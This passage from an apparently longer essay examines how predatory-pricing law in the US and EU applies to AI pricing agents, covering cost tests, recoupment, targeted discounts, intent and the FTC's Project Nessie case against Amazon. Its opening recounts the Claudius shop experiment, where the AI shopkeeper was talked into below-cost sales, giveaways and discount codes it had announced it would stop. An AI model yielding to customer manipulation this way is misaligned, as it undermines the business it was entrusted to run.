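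After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others began ordering metal cubes. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost and sold some for less than it had paid. Employees talked it into giving them discount codes, and it gave away a bag of crisps and at least one cube. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers were getting the staff discount, Claudius announced it would stop offering the codes, then started again within days. It also ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online.

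The purchase price of a cube is a variable cost under any accounting method, so these prices were below average variable cost. They were not predatory, because Claudius had no dominant position and wasn't trying to drive out competitors. Customers had pushed many of the prices down, and Anthropic suggests that Claudius's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree.

A dominant retailer whose agent behaved the same way would fail the cost test. Areeda and Turner thought their rule was easy to follow because a firm knows its current price and its recent variable costs. Claudius could have looked up both, but it often didn't. Under AKZO, the retailer's prices would fall in the lowest band, where the court infers from the price itself that the firm aimed to eliminate competitors. The retailer could still argue an objective justification, but the Commission notes that the EU courts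 have never accepted a dominant firm's claim that its predatory prices did not distort competition. In the United States, the plaintiff would have met the cost requirement but would still have to prove likely recoupment.

Punishing a firm that priced below cost through incompetence is a mistake if the price-cost test is meant to find firms that gave up profit to exclude a rival. The reason for the price matters less if the test is meant to protect rivals with the same costs, because even an efficient competitor cannot survive for long against a dominant seller that keeps pricing below cost.

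Incompetence is also becoming a weaker explanation for a long run of loss-making prices as agents grow more capable. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that newer models and better tools made the shop profitable in the project's second phase. Customers could still manipulate a capable agent into selling at a loss.

### Exclusion at prices above cost

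The largest gap in the cost test is that a firm can drive out a rival without pricing below its own cost, which is generally lawful in the United States. The Supreme Court said in *Brooke Group* that such exclusion either reflects the firm's lower costs, and so is ordinary competition, or is too hard for courts to control without "intolerable risks of chilling legitimate price cutting". A court that mistakes competition for predation discourages the conduct that antitrust law exists to protect. Firms might also use lawsuits to keep their competitors' prices high.

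Areeda and Turner had given similar reasons. In their example, a monopolist's average total cost is $80 and its most profitable price is $100, but it charges $90 to keep out newcomers whose costs are $91. They saw this as competition on the merits, since only less efficient firms stay out and buyers save $10. They also doubted that a court could do better, because it would have to decide what price was reasonable and revise it whenever costs or demand changed.

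Because of the price floor, every exclusion by the agents that Pieroth and colleagues trained would pass the cost test in the United States. The Commission's guidelines also state that prices above average total cost cannot be predatory. In the example worked by hand, Firm X's cut from 0.64 to 0.55 was predatory by Ordover and Willig's definition, but X would win in court because its unit cost was 0.51.

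This gap matters because much of the theory of predation falls within it. Crocioni and Giardino-Karlinger review models in which a predator builds a reputation, misleads its rival about costs or cuts off its rival's funding, and find that none requires a price below short-run marginal cost. Rey and colleagues similarly find that predation in their model does not require below-cost pricing.

Edlin argues that the Supreme Court's reasoning overlooks firms that never enter the market. Suppose a monopolist with a unit cost of $2 charges $10. A newcomer with a cost of $5 could offer buyers a price of $7. The monopolist could legally respond by charging $4.99, because that is still above its own cost. Expecting this, the newcomer stays out and buyers keep paying $10. The usual defence of the rule is that courts should not give up certain low prices today for the chance of competition later. In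 Edlin's example there are no low prices today to give up, because the threat of a price cut keeps the newcomer out.

Edlin, who co-founded the company bepress, also describes a real case from its history. In 2004, bepress began selling email announcements of academic papers at much lower prices than SSRN, the dominant provider. It quickly attracted customers, but SSRN then matched its price for anyone who was thinking of switching, and bepress left that market. This is one account from an interested party, and firms in a healthy market also match competitors' offers.

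The $4.99 price isn't predatory in Ordover and Willig's sense either. With the newcomer in the market, it is the most profitable price the monopolist could charge, so the monopolist sacrifices no profit. Edlin objects that buyers can lose from exclusion even when the monopolist gives up no profit. Defenders of the rule reply that the law shouldn't encourage inefficient firms to enter a market. Edlin answers that even an inefficient competitor can force prices down, and may become more efficient if it survives.

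Firm X is a stronger example against the rule because it did sacrifice profit. To prove the sacrifice, though, a court would need to know what X would have charged if its rivals could not leave the market. Pieroth and colleagues could calculate this price because they had designed the market.

*The Paradox of Predatory Pricing* (Kirkwood, 2022) compares two ways to loosen the American test. One would allow challenges to above-cost prices, and the other would keep the cost requirement but drop the need to prove recoupment. Kirkwood prefers the second, because a court can compare a price with a cost more reliably than it can predict which price cuts will create lasting monopoly power. Plaintiffs would have to show that the firm had no justification for its below-cost price, so a seller could explain that its agent was exploring. Kirkwood accepts that this approach would not cover above-cost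 predation.

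## Whether the losses could be recouped

A plaintiff in the United States who has shown that a price was below cost must also show that the seller was likely to recoup its losses. Few succeed. Leslie (2013) argues in *Predatory Pricing and Recoupment* that this requirement has effectively ended predatory pricing claims, and Kirkwood notes that no such case has led to an injunction or treble damages for over a generation. The requirement rests on beliefs about how predation works, and pricing software may undermine some of them.

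### From Matsushita to Brooke Group

Early American courts did not ask for proof of recoupment. The idea took hold with *Matsushita Elec. Industrial Co. v. Zenith Radio* (1986), in which American television makers accused Japanese competitors of conspiring to sell at very low prices in the United States for about two decades. The Supreme Court treated the forgone profits as an investment, which makes sense only if the investor expects to get back more than it put in. By this test, the alleged plan looked irrational. After twenty years, RCA and Zenith, both American, still had the two largest market shares, together about 40 per cent. To recover their losses with interest, the Japanese firms would have had to keep prices high for many years without undercutting one another or attracting new competitors. The Court added that predatory pricing schemes are "rarely tried, and even more rarely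 successful".

In *Matsushita*, the Court used the recoupment argument to decide whether an alleged conspiracy was plausible enough to justify a trial. Leslie's 2013 article describes how a federal appeals court then applied the same reasoning to a single seller, which Leslie considers a mistake. In *Brooke Group*, the Supreme Court made recoupment a separate element of the claim. The plaintiff must show a "dangerous probability" of recoupment under section 2 of the Sherman Act, but only a "reasonable prospect" under the Robinson-Patman Act, the price discrimination law that Liggett relied on in that case.

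The plaintiff must first show that the low prices could drive the rival out or make it raise its own prices. That depends on how long the losses last and how much money and determination each side has. The plaintiff must then show that prices would probably stay high long enough to repay the losses with interest.

The Court's main reason was that unsuccessful predation is "in general a boon to consumers", because buyers as a group get low prices and the predator never earns back its losses. In *Recoupment, Market Power, and Predatory Pricing*, Kaplow (2018) explains that the likelihood of recoupment is also evidence of why the price was low. A firm that wants profit will not start a price war it expects to lose money on, so if recoupment was never likely, the low price probably had another explanation.

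Leslie objects that the requirement can favour the more aggressive predator. Suppose a firm's average variable cost is $10 and it sells a million units a year. It charges $9 for two years, drives out its rivals, and then charges $11 for three years until a newcomer arrives. It has lost $2 million and gained $3 million, so a court could hold it liable. If it had charged $8 instead of $9, it would have lost $4 million for the same gain, and the claim would fail, although the firm would still have driven out its rivals and charged later buyers the same high price. The Court could reply that buyers as a group end up $1 million better off in the second case, but those who bought only during the three expensive years would still be worse off.

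### Why EU law does not require recoupment

The EU's Court of Justice held in 2009 that the European Commission could find predatory pricing without showing that the company could recoup its losses, according to CMS's *ECJ clarifies test for predatory pricing*. The case concerned Wanadoo, a French internet provider that later became part of France Télécom. The Commission had found that Wanadoo abused a dominant position by selling high-speed internet access below cost.

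The court reasoned that even a dominant firm that cannot recoup its losses may strengthen its position when competitors leave, and that customers then have less choice. Evidence that the firm could recoup its losses may still help to rule out an innocent reason for a price below average variable cost, or to prove a plan to eliminate a competitor when the price is between average variable cost and average total cost.

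The difference partly reflects which firms each law covers. Article 102 applies only to firms already dominant, so an authority must establish that competition is weak before it considers the price. Section 2 also covers firms trying to become monopolists, whose future monopoly can only be predicted. Where an American defendant already has monopoly power, Kaplow questions what the recoupment test adds, because courts use much the same evidence to assess monopoly power and recoupment.

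A dominant seller in Europe therefore can't defend its pricing agent merely by showing that it was unlikely to recoup its losses from the price war, though that defence could win the case in the United States.

### Measuring losses and gains

A plaintiff can prove recoupment by estimating the predator's losses and gains and comparing them, which Cheng and Nowag call the direct approach. The alternative is structural proof, in which a court looks at whether the market would allow high prices to last. High barriers to entry help the plaintiff's case, as does a lack of spare capacity among the remaining competitors. In *Brooke Group*, the Court said that judges could dismiss a claim without a trial if the market was very competitive, if entry was easy, or if the seller could not expand enough to serve its rivals' customers.

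American courts more often use structural proof. It needs less information, and it may be the only practical choice if the victim sues during the price war, before there are any gains to count.

Direct proof also requires a court to decide what counts as a loss. Under the negative-profit measure, the loss is only the amount by which the seller's costs exceed its revenue. Under the profit-sacrifice measure, it is how much less the seller earned than it would have in competition with the rival, not how much less than it earned before the rival arrived.

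Cheng and Nowag use an example to show why the choice of measure matters. A firm has 100 customers, each paying $100 for something that costs $50 to make. When a newcomer arrives, the firm cuts its price to $20 for the 30 customers who might switch. It loses $900 on them but earns $3,500 on the other 70, for a total profit of $2,600. Under the negative-profit measure, the firm has no loss to recoup, so the claim fails. If the firm had shared the market, it would have sold 80 units at $85 and earned $2,800, so under the other measure it sacrificed $200.

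On one reading, *Brooke Group* implicitly adopts the negative-profit measure. If courts keep to that reading, a seller that limits its price cuts to a small group of customers could drive out its rivals without ever incurring a loss that a court would count.

### How targeting reduces the loss

In a 2023 article on pricing algorithms, Leslie argues that software has made the usual reasons for doubting predation obsolete. Sceptics say that a large predator loses far more than its small victim, but Leslie answers that software can limit the price cuts to the victim's customers. Sceptics also say that nobody will believe a firm's threat to keep losing money, but Leslie argues that an algorithm can commit to doing so. Finally, they expect rivals to return once prices rise, and Leslie responds by pointing to new ways of recouping the loss.

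The earlier targeted-price example shows how much targeting can save a seller. The seller's costs are 10 per unit, and its 800 loyal buyers pay 12. If it shares the market, the rival serves the 200 contested buyers and the seller earns 1,600 a month. Suppose that charging 7 for six months would drive the rival out, whether the seller offers that price to everyone or only to the contested buyers. Afterwards all 1,000 buyers pay 13, and the seller earns 3,000 a month, 1,400 more than when it shared the market.

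| | Price of 7 for everyone | Price of 7 for contested buyers only |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly profit during the price war | −3,000 | 1,000 |
| Six-month loss, negative-profit measure | 18,000 | None |
| Six-month loss, profit-sacrifice measure | 27,600 | 3,600 |
| Months of monopoly needed to recover the sacrifice | About 20 | Under 3 |

Interest at 1 per cent a month lengthens the time needed to recover the sacrifice from the uniform price cut to about 23 months. The targeted cut still takes less than three months.

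Cheng and Nowag suggest that the choice between the two measures matters less than using the same one for losses and gains, at least when a seller does not target its price cuts. The example shows that the choice can matter even without targeting. With a uniform price of 7, the seller loses 18,000, and a monopoly profit of 3,000 a month repays that in six months. But the seller would have earned 1,600 a month without a price war. If a new rival arrived after a year of monopoly, the seller would have made 18,000 in total over the eighteen months, compared with 28,800 from sharing the market. By the negative-profit measure, it would have recouped its loss twice over, although it would have done better to leave the rival alone. By the same measure, the seller made no loss in the targeted price war, which did leave it better off.

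As one remedy, Cheng and Nowag consider counting only the customers whose prices changed. In the example, this gives a loss of 600 a month on the contested buyers, or 3,600 over six months, which matches the profit sacrifice. A court could calculate that loss from sales records without estimating what the seller would have earned in a hypothetical market.

However, most of the buyers who pay the higher price later never got the discount. The 800 loyal buyers are never charged the discounted price of 7, but they do pay 13 once the seller has a monopoly. If a new rival arrived after two months of monopoly, the seller would have recovered only 2,800 of the 3,600 it lost, so recoupment would have failed, but loyal buyers would still have paid 1,600 extra. The Court was right that failed predation can benefit buyers as a group, but when the discount is targeted, most of them may get no benefit.

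Targeting also makes the risk of new entry less important. Suppose the seller has at least one month alone, and then each month there is a fixed chance that a new rival enters and ends the monopoly. Ignoring interest, the uniform price war is profitable only if that chance is below about 5 per cent, while the targeted one is profitable if it is below about 39 per cent.

Cheng and Nowag argue that structural proof rests on an implicit assumption of a large loss, which only a long and secure monopoly could repay. If targeting makes the loss much smaller, a court should accept lower barriers to entry as sufficient. The example supports them, because a market that a new rival enters about every five months would suit a targeted price war but not a traditional one.

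A small loss also makes predation worth trying even when it will probably fail. If the rival had only a one in four chance of leaving after six months, the seller would need to expect more than six years of monopoly to justify the uniform price cut, but would need less than eleven months to justify the targeted one.

### Whether sellers can target so precisely

The chain's petrol station could not target discounts with the price on its sign, because every driver pays the same. To target discounts, a seller must be able to charge people different prices, know which of them might leave, and keep the others from getting the discount.

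Online sellers are in a better position. PYMNTS's *Between Efficiency and Illegality* describes surveillance pricing, which uses details such as a shopper's mouse movements, social media likes and time spent viewing content. A speaker at the FTC's *Competition Snuffed Out* event expected technology to give firms new ways to engage in predation and mentioned targeted prices as one use of algorithms. Neither account shows that a firm has used such data to drive out a rival.

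The closest real case that Cheng and Nowag describe involved workers rather than shoppers. Uber's Hell programme collected data on the drivers available through a competitor's app and matched it with Uber's own records to identify drivers who worked for both. Uber then offered those drivers more trips, and special bonuses if they completed enough rides in a week. A competitor that couldn't identify the same drivers would have had to raise pay for all its drivers.

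Identifying a driver who uses two apps is easier than predicting whether a shopper will switch. Cheng and Nowag accept that fully personalised pricing was still mostly theoretical in 2023, but their argument requires only that a firm can roughly separate customers who might leave from those who won't.

The division can be rough, but it still has to be fairly accurate. If the seller's software mistakes a quarter of the loyal buyers for contested ones, it gives 200 people an unnecessary discount. The sacrifice over six months rises from 3,600 to 9,600, and recovering it takes about seven months instead of under three. Loyal buyers could deliberately cause the same problem by browsing a competitor's site if they learned that doing so got them a lower price.

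The rival can use targeting too. If it can identify the seller's loyal buyers, it can offer them a price of 11 and earn 1 on each one it wins. It then has income to replace what it loses on the contested buyers, and the seller has to cut the prices that fund its price war. Cheng and Nowag therefore want courts to consider how well each side can target customers. A dominant seller will often have the advantage because it has years of data on its own customers, while a newcomer may know almost nothing about them.

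All of this concerns what a firm could do with the right software and data, and doesn't show that an agent would find the strategy by itself. The agents that Pieroth and colleagues trained each set one price for all buyers, so they couldn't learn to target particular buyers. An agent that could set separate prices would lose much less each time it tried a price war, which might make predation easier to discover, but it would also have many more combinations of prices to explore.

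### Whether a rival would believe the threat

A rival that expects a price war to end soon has good reason to wait it out, as in the model by Rey and colleagues. A predator that convinces its rival the war will continue could therefore avoid much of the cost.

Leslie argues that algorithms can commit to predation in ways that people cannot. A manager who sees losses every day may give up, but a program will continue until somebody changes it. For example, a seller could run a rule that always undercuts a newcomer by 5 per cent, and make sure the newcomer knows about it.

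The weakness in this argument is that a manager who would have ended a price war by hand can end it just as easily by editing a setting in the program, and the rival knows that. The argument also requires the rival to know what the program will do, which sellers normally keep secret. The rival can watch the seller's prices, but six weeks of undercutting look the same whether the software will continue for another six months or stop tomorrow.

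An agent that keeps learning commits the seller to a price war even less firmly than a fixed rule does. Each day of losses can lower the agent's estimate of what the price war is worth, so it may learn to stop if a rival holds out. The seller could prevent this by switching off learning, but the agent would then continue the price war even if the rival turned out to have much more money than expected.

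Some theory supports the idea that software can make threats credible, but in it both firms stay in the market and buyers pay more. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) describes a market in which one firm can change its prices faster than the other. The slower firm knows that the faster one will undercut it, so it has less reason to compete on price. It charges more than the competitive price and accepts losing some customers. The faster firm charges slightly less than its rival, but still more than the competitive price. A seller that can keep a rival from competing hard on price this way has less reason to spend money driving it out.

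A firm may not need a binding commitment if it has the kind of reputation for fighting competitors that *Venture Predation* (2023) describes. If a chain uses the same agent at all its petrol stations and fights a long price war in one town, independents elsewhere might decide not to open. The chain might never recover its losses in that town, and a court that looked only there would miss what it gained elsewhere. Leslie's 2013 article lists recoupment in other places and through other products among the possibilities judges often overlook.

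### Whether rivals would return

In *Matsushita*, the Court expected monopoly prices to attract new competitors before the predators could recover their losses. Leslie's 2013 article argues that judges too often assume that entry is easy. The 2023 article adds that algorithms offer new ways to recoup, including price manipulation and lock-in, which makes it hard for customers to leave.

Cheng and Nowag describe another method, in which the seller waits until the rival has gone and then raises prices only for loyal buyers, leaving little for a newcomer to win. In the example, the seller might charge loyal buyers 13 and contested buyers 10.50. It would earn 2,500 a month, 900 more than when it shared the market, and recover its targeted sacrifice of 3,600 in four months. A newcomer with the same unit cost could earn at most 0.50 on each of the 200 contested buyers, which might not cover its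 fixed costs.

If loyal buyers were willing to pay 13, the seller could presumably have charged them that much from the start. Cheng and Nowag reply that the rival's exit changes what the seller can charge, because buyers then have fewer alternatives. Winning the rival's customers can also make existing ones less likely to leave, if the product becomes more valuable to each user as others join.

Software can also help rivals return. A merchant that stopped selling a product on an online marketplace may be able to list it again the same day, and repricing software can alert it when the price goes up. The independent on the empty road would have to reopen a petrol station. Whether rivals return therefore depends more on the market than on the algorithm. Cutting prices for contested buyers gives a predator little protection against a competitor with almost no fixed costs.

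Targeting has the most support of Leslie's three answers, because the saving follows from simple arithmetic wherever a seller has good enough data. Whether commitment works depends on what the rival knows and believes. The new ways to recoup losses are most useful where entering the market was already difficult.

### Recoupment by taming the rival

A predator can also recoup its losses while its victim stays in business. In *Brooke Group*, Liggett argued that Brown & Williamson sold generic cigarettes at a loss to force Liggett to raise its own generic prices, not to drive it out of the market. Cheap generics were taking sales from the expensive brands on which the big manufacturers made most of their money, and fewer smokers would switch if generics cost more. On this theory, the companies would then keep prices high by tacit coordination, in which each firm avoids undercutting the others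 without any agreement.

The Court accepted that a jury could find that Brown & Williamson had planned this and had sold below cost for about 18 months. Liggett lost because the Court did not think Brown & Williamson could have recouped its losses. The Court called tacit coordination the least likely way to recoup, but it refused to rule the theory out altogether.

One reason was that the predator would pay for the whole price war but share the reward. Brown & Williamson sold 11 to 12 per cent of the country's cigarettes, so the industry had to gain about $9 for the company to recover each $1 it invested. The Court also doubted that the companies could coordinate without talking. They competed through rebates, coupons and stickers as well as list prices, which made it hard for rivals to monitor everything. Any of them could have mistaken the price cuts for ordinary competition and responded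 with cuts of its own. R. J. Reynolds, one of the two biggest manufacturers, refused to follow when Brown & Williamson tried to raise generic prices in 1985. Over the five years after the alleged predation, generics grew from 4 per cent of the market to more than 15 per cent.

The collusion experiments weaken the Court's doubts about coordination without communication, because agents that could not communicate still learned to keep prices high. But the agents that Calvano and colleagues trained each set only one price, and they did much worse when a competitor came and went or was new to them. The cigarette companies could compete in many ways, and their market was changing quickly. Fisher (2025) also cites theoretical models in which better forecasts make a cartel less stable, because firms that expect high demand are tempted to undercut the cartel price.

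Software doesn't change how the firms divide the gain from higher prices, but a larger predator keeps more of it. Suppose the seller in the example uses a price war to get its rival to raise its price, and both then charge 13. The seller keeps its 800 loyal buyers and earns 800 a month more than before, while the rival earns an extra 200 on the contested buyers. The seller recovers the profit it gave up through targeted price cuts in four and a half months, whereas recovering the losses from a uniform cut would take about 35. For the seller to recover each $1 it invested in the price war, the two firms together would need to gain only $1.25. Once the rival has raised its price, it has no reason to resist, since it earns more than it did before the war.

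Even so, much of what the agents learned in those experiments would be lawful, whether or not it counted as predation. The Court said in *Brooke Group* that it would be illogical to condemn a firm for cutting its price to the competitive level to show a maverick that undercutting is unprofitable. Punishing a rival with above-cost prices would therefore not support a predatory pricing claim, even if high prices returned afterwards. Liggett's theory requires below-cost prices, and those experiments were not designed to test whether agents would sell at a loss to discipline a competitor.

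### Whose expectation counts

When an agent starts a price war, its owner may never have considered whether the losses could be recovered, but a plaintiff can still satisfy this element. The Court's phrases "reasonable prospect" and "dangerous probability" concern what was likely in the market, which can be proved with evidence about entry barriers, capacity and costs. A claim of attempted monopolisation separately requires intent.

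Kaplow points out that courts have not settled whether recoupment means that the firm actually expected to recover its losses, that a reasonable firm in its position would have expected to, or that it did recover them. Only the first meaning raises a special difficulty when software set the price, and American courts let a plaintiff rely on either a plausible prospect of recoupment or profits the firm later made.

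However, the prospect of recoupment is weaker evidence about an agent than about a careful human seller. Kaplow assumes that the firm seeks profit and understands its market. An agent with a discount factor of zero might sell at a loss because its estimates are wrong, even in a market where predation would be very profitable. Another agent might start a price war it had no chance of winning because it had learned in a simulator where rivals gave up easily. Its owner could not convincingly argue that no seller would attempt predation that was bound to fail.

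Cheng and Nowag take almost the opposite view. They argue that a learning algorithm designed to maximise profit would sell below cost only if it expected to recoup, so a court learns nothing by examining recoupment separately. This goes too far because, as they note, learning algorithms also give up profit to experiment. Their argument fits a fully trained agent that gives weight to later profit and has stopped experimenting.

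For some agents, a court might be able to check whether the losses were likely to be recouped. The Q-learning agent in the earlier petrol example estimated that having the road to itself was worth €350,000 more than sharing it with the independent. If the chain had saved a copy of the agent from the day the price war began, an expert could compare that figure with the expected cost of the war.

Courts already use companies' forecasts in a similar way. In *Brooke Group*, the Court relied on a 1984 planning document in which Brown & Williamson predicted that cheap cigarettes would reach 10 per cent of the market by 1988 if it stayed out of that segment. Their share reached more than 12 per cent after it entered, which undermined Liggett's claim that Brown & Williamson had slowed the segment's growth. An agent's estimates could be used as similar evidence, and a court would also have to ask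 how reliable they were.

The accuracy of the estimates depends on the agent's experience, so estimates learned in a simulator may reflect the programmer's assumptions more than the real market. The agent may also assign a high value to a price cut because customers stay loyal after a discount, which has nothing to do with excluding a rival. The estimates should therefore be compared between similar situations with and without the rival.

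The agent's discount factor can also distort the result. With a daily discount factor of 0.99, the chain's agent would calculate a net loss from a hundred-day price war even if the chain would recoup its losses within three months. A court applying the American test should discount the agent's forecasts of sales and profits, if they are reliable, at an ordinary interest rate.

Some agents would provide no such figures. One trained with Reinforce, for example, may store only a rule for setting prices, with no estimate of what each price is worth. The plaintiff would then have to rely on evidence about the market, as it would against a human seller who had left no documents.

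## Intent when no person chose the strategy

A plaintiff can prove likely recoupment without knowing what anyone at the firm had in mind. But some predatory pricing claims also depend on intent, meaning a purpose or knowledge that a court attributes to a person or firm. The kind of intent differs between offences, and some offences require no separate proof of intent.

### Where American law requires intent

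Section 2 of the Sherman Act covers both monopolisation and attempted monopolisation. Monopolisation requires only general intent, so the plaintiff must show that the firm meant to do what it did, but not that it sought a monopoly. The classic statement comes from *Alcoa*, a 1945 case against a company that controlled over 90 per cent of the American supply of new aluminium ingot. Judge Learned Hand saw no sense in requiring anything more specific, because "no monopolist monopolizes unconscious of what he is doing". He found it enough that Alcoa had kept adding capacity before newcomers could enter.

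A firm with a learning agent could be the unconscious monopolist that Hand thought impossible. It might keep its monopoly through price wars that no manager ordered or even noticed. But courts now put less weight on awareness than Hand's phrase suggests. They ask whether the firm acquired or kept its power "willfully". Judge John Chun of the US District Court for the Western District of Washington explains in *Sealed Order on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss & Plaintiffs' Motion to Bifurcate* (2024), from a case against Amazon, that a plaintiff meets this requirement by showing that the firm used anticompetitive conduct. On that reading, a monopolist's price war could be wilful even if nobody planned it.

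Attempted monopolisation is harder to prove against such a firm. In *Spectrum Sports v. McQuillan* (1993), the Supreme Court required anticompetitive conduct, a dangerous probability of achieving monopoly power, and specific intent to monopolise. Specific intent means aiming to gain monopoly power, not just to win customers. A victim that sues during the price war may have to allege attempt because the firm has no monopoly yet. The Court did accept that predatory conduct may be enough to prove the intent, though not the dangerous probability.

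American judges give little weight in pricing cases to documents that show hostility toward rivals. In 1989, a federal appeals court rejected a predatory pricing claim against Rose Acre Farms despite evidence that it had threatened to run a competitor out of the egg business. Judge Frank Easterbrook reasoned that firms always want to take their rivals' sales, so proving that they want to does not distinguish predation from competition. Sethi quotes similar remarks from other cases in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*. In *Brooke Group*, the Supreme Court said that even "an act of pure malice" against a competitor does not by itself violate federal antitrust law. In the case against Microsoft, an appeals court treated a monopolist's intent as relevant only where it helps show the conduct's likely effect.

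Sethi concludes that subjective intent is neither necessary nor sufficient for antitrust liability. This fairly summarises the cases on agreements between competitors, which are Sethi's subject, but it goes too far for attempted monopolisation, which requires specific intent.

### Where EU law requires intent

The EU's Court of Justice has described abuse of a dominant position as an objective concept since a 1979 case against the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche. In a 2012 case against Tomra, which makes machines that collect empty bottles, it confirmed that the Commission does not have to prove intent to exclude competitors. The Commission may still use evidence of intent.

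Predatory pricing is partly an exception. For prices between average variable cost and average total cost, the *AKZO* test requires the Commission to prove a plan to eliminate a competitor, because firms often have innocent reasons to charge such prices for a while.

Intent also matters for fines, which the Commission can impose only if the firm broke the rules intentionally or negligently. An infringement counts as intentional if the firm could not have been unaware that its conduct was anticompetitive, even if it did not know it was breaking the law.

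| Legal question | State of mind required |
|---|---|
| US monopolisation | General intent, which anticompetitive conduct can establish |
| US attempted monopolisation | Specific intent to monopolise |
| EU abuse, price below average variable cost | None proved separately, because the court infers the aim from the price |
| EU abuse, price between average variable and average total cost | A plan to eliminate a competitor |
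| EU fine | Intention or negligence |

At the petrol station's price of €1.60 a litre, a European case against a dominant chain would depend entirely on proving a plan. At €1.48, if the chain did not yet have a monopoly, an American plaintiff would have to prove specific intent as well as likely recoupment.

The lack of documents showing intent therefore most weakens a European case about prices between average variable cost and average total cost, and an American claim of attempted monopolisation.

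### What proof of a plan has looked like

In *AKZO*, the evidence included threats. ECS sold mainly to flour millers, but in 1979 it began supplying a chemical to plastics makers, who were important customers of AKZO. At two meetings late that year, AKZO threatened to cut its prices for flour additives unless ECS left the plastics business. ECS refused, and AKZO then offered low prices to ECS's flour customers. The court could therefore compare AKZO's threats with the prices it later offered.

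In the Wanadoo case, the Commission relied on internal documents about "pre-empting" the market for high-speed internet access. Wanadoo dismissed them as informal remarks, but the EU's General Court noted that they came from managers and accepted them as evidence of a plan.

The Commission relied on both documents and conduct in its 2019 decision against Qualcomm. Qualcomm sold chips that connected devices to 3G networks. Icera, a small rival, made chips for dongles, which plugged into laptops to give them a mobile connection. The Commission found that between mid-2009 and mid-2011, Qualcomm sold three of its chips below cost to Huawei and ZTE, two customers that Icera needed to grow. It measured most of the prices against long-run average incremental cost, which can stand in for average total cost, so it also had to show that Qualcomm planned to eliminate Icera.

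According to the Commission, internal documents showed that Qualcomm feared Icera might expand from dongles into the much larger market for smartphone chips. The price cuts were consistent with that fear, because Qualcomm offered them to the customers that could have given Icera the volume and reputation to expand. Qualcomm objected that the case concerned a short period and a very small number of chips. In September 2024 the General Court rejected almost all of its arguments and reduced the fine from about €242 million to €238.7 million.

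Documents showing intent exist because a sales manager who offers a discount to keep a competitor small usually has to explain it to somebody. An agent can change a price without having to persuade anyone, so it may leave no such documents.

### Amazon's Project Nessie

American courts have come closest to this problem in a case about software that allegedly raised prices. The FTC and a group of states sued Amazon in September 2023, in part over Project Nessie, an algorithm that Amazon began using in 2014. They allege that the algorithm predicted whether the online store with the lowest price for a product would follow an Amazon price increase, and that Amazon raised its prices where a competitor was most likely to follow.

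Nobody alleges that Amazon agreed on prices with those stores. Each of them reacted to prices it could see, and the Sherman Act does not prohibit that. The FTC instead relied on section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair methods of competition" and can cover somewhat more conduct. Amazon asked Judge Chun to dismiss the claim.

Both sides relied on *Ethyl*, a 1984 appeals court ruling about producers of lead additives for petrol. The court said that pricing without an agreement could be unfair only if there was some sign of oppressiveness, such as an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of an independent legitimate business reason. Chun quoted both examples but required the FTC to allege evidence of anticompetitive intent or purpose. He ruled in September 2024 that it had done so.

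Allegations about what Amazon had learned satisfied Chun. Early experiments allegedly showed that competitors often matched Amazon's higher prices. Amazon then allegedly realised that it could raise prices with less risk of shoppers finding a cheaper offer elsewhere, and aimed its increases at products where competitors were matching it. Elsewhere in the order, Chun describes allegations that Amazon switched Nessie on and off at least eight times between 2015 and 2019. An executive allegedly asked in January 2022 about turning on "our old friend" again, perhaps with new targeting.

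Sethi reads the order as allowing an FTC Act claim over a single firm's algorithm only if anticompetitive intent is shown. If that is right, the claim would not cover an agent that found the same strategy without any experiments or emails. *Ethyl*'s other example, the lack of an independent legitimate reason for the conduct, might close part of that gap. A firm that gave up profit only to make a rival leave would have no such reason for its price, whatever its managers knew. Chun did not need to decide whether that would be enough without intent.

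The order's critics on the other side include ITIF (2024), a technology policy think tank, which argues that Chun misapplied *Ethyl* by stopping once he had found that the FTC alleged intent. The law firm BCLP describes the ruling as the first by a federal court in over 40 years to uphold a claim based on section 5 alone. The firm advises clients to check whether they or their vendors use similar price-copying algorithms, and whether their own documents contain similar evidence of intent.

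Chun had to accept the FTC's allegations as true at that stage, so he has not decided what Amazon did or intended. In April 2025 he rejected Amazon's argument that the FTC had no power to seek a permanent injunction in his court, as MLex reported in *Amazon motion for judgment on the pleadings rejected* (2025). He also refused to let Amazon appeal that ruling early, according to Courthouse News. The trial is set for 29 March 2027, according to MLex's *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027* (2025).

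In October 2026 Amazon asked Chun to dismiss part of the case, according to Action Network's campaign page *Tell the FTC and Your State Attorney General*. Rhodes (2026) reports in *Price Fixing* that both sides responded to each other's motions on 25 November and that replies are due on 23 December. Chun will hear the trial without a jury. The trial date may still move. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* describes a dispute over whether delays in a California case against Amazon should push it back.

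### When the only instruction is to maximise profit

People designed Project Nessie around competitors' reactions, ran experiments and discussed the results. Suppose instead that the petrol chain rents a learning agent and instructs it only to maximise profit. No one at the chain ever mentions the independent in an email, but the agent charges €1.60 for a hundred days, the independent closes, and the agent then raises the price to €2.00.

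A court cannot easily substitute the agent's state of mind for the missing emails. Sethi compares pricing algorithms to the person in the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, who follows a rulebook to write fluent Chinese without understanding it. On this view, an agent manipulates data and intends nothing. Philosophers dispute the comparison, and formal definitions of intention can avoid the dispute, but courts are more used to looking for a purpose in the firm. A court could examine why people designed the agent as they did, what managers knew about its prices, or what purpose best explains the prices.

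### The designers' purpose

The legal scholar Michal Gal, whom Sethi quotes, argues that a programmer's intent to create coordination through an algorithm and a user's intent to employ it can together supply the intent that an agreement requires. The same reasoning could apply to predation if a programmer meant the agent to exclude rivals and a seller chose it for that reason.

This approach is attractive because designers make their choices before the price war and often leave a record of them. A reward that includes a bonus when a competitor closes would be as good evidence of intent as a memo. An input that estimates a competitor's cash reserves, or a component that forecasts when the competitor will run out of money, might be too. The allegations against Nessie also infer intent from design, since a forecast of whether competitors will follow a price increase has an obvious use.

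An agent's design can also help a firm defend itself. An agent with a discount factor of zero gives no weight to profit after a rival's exit, so its designers can hardly have meant it to sacrifice current profit to earn more once the rival left.

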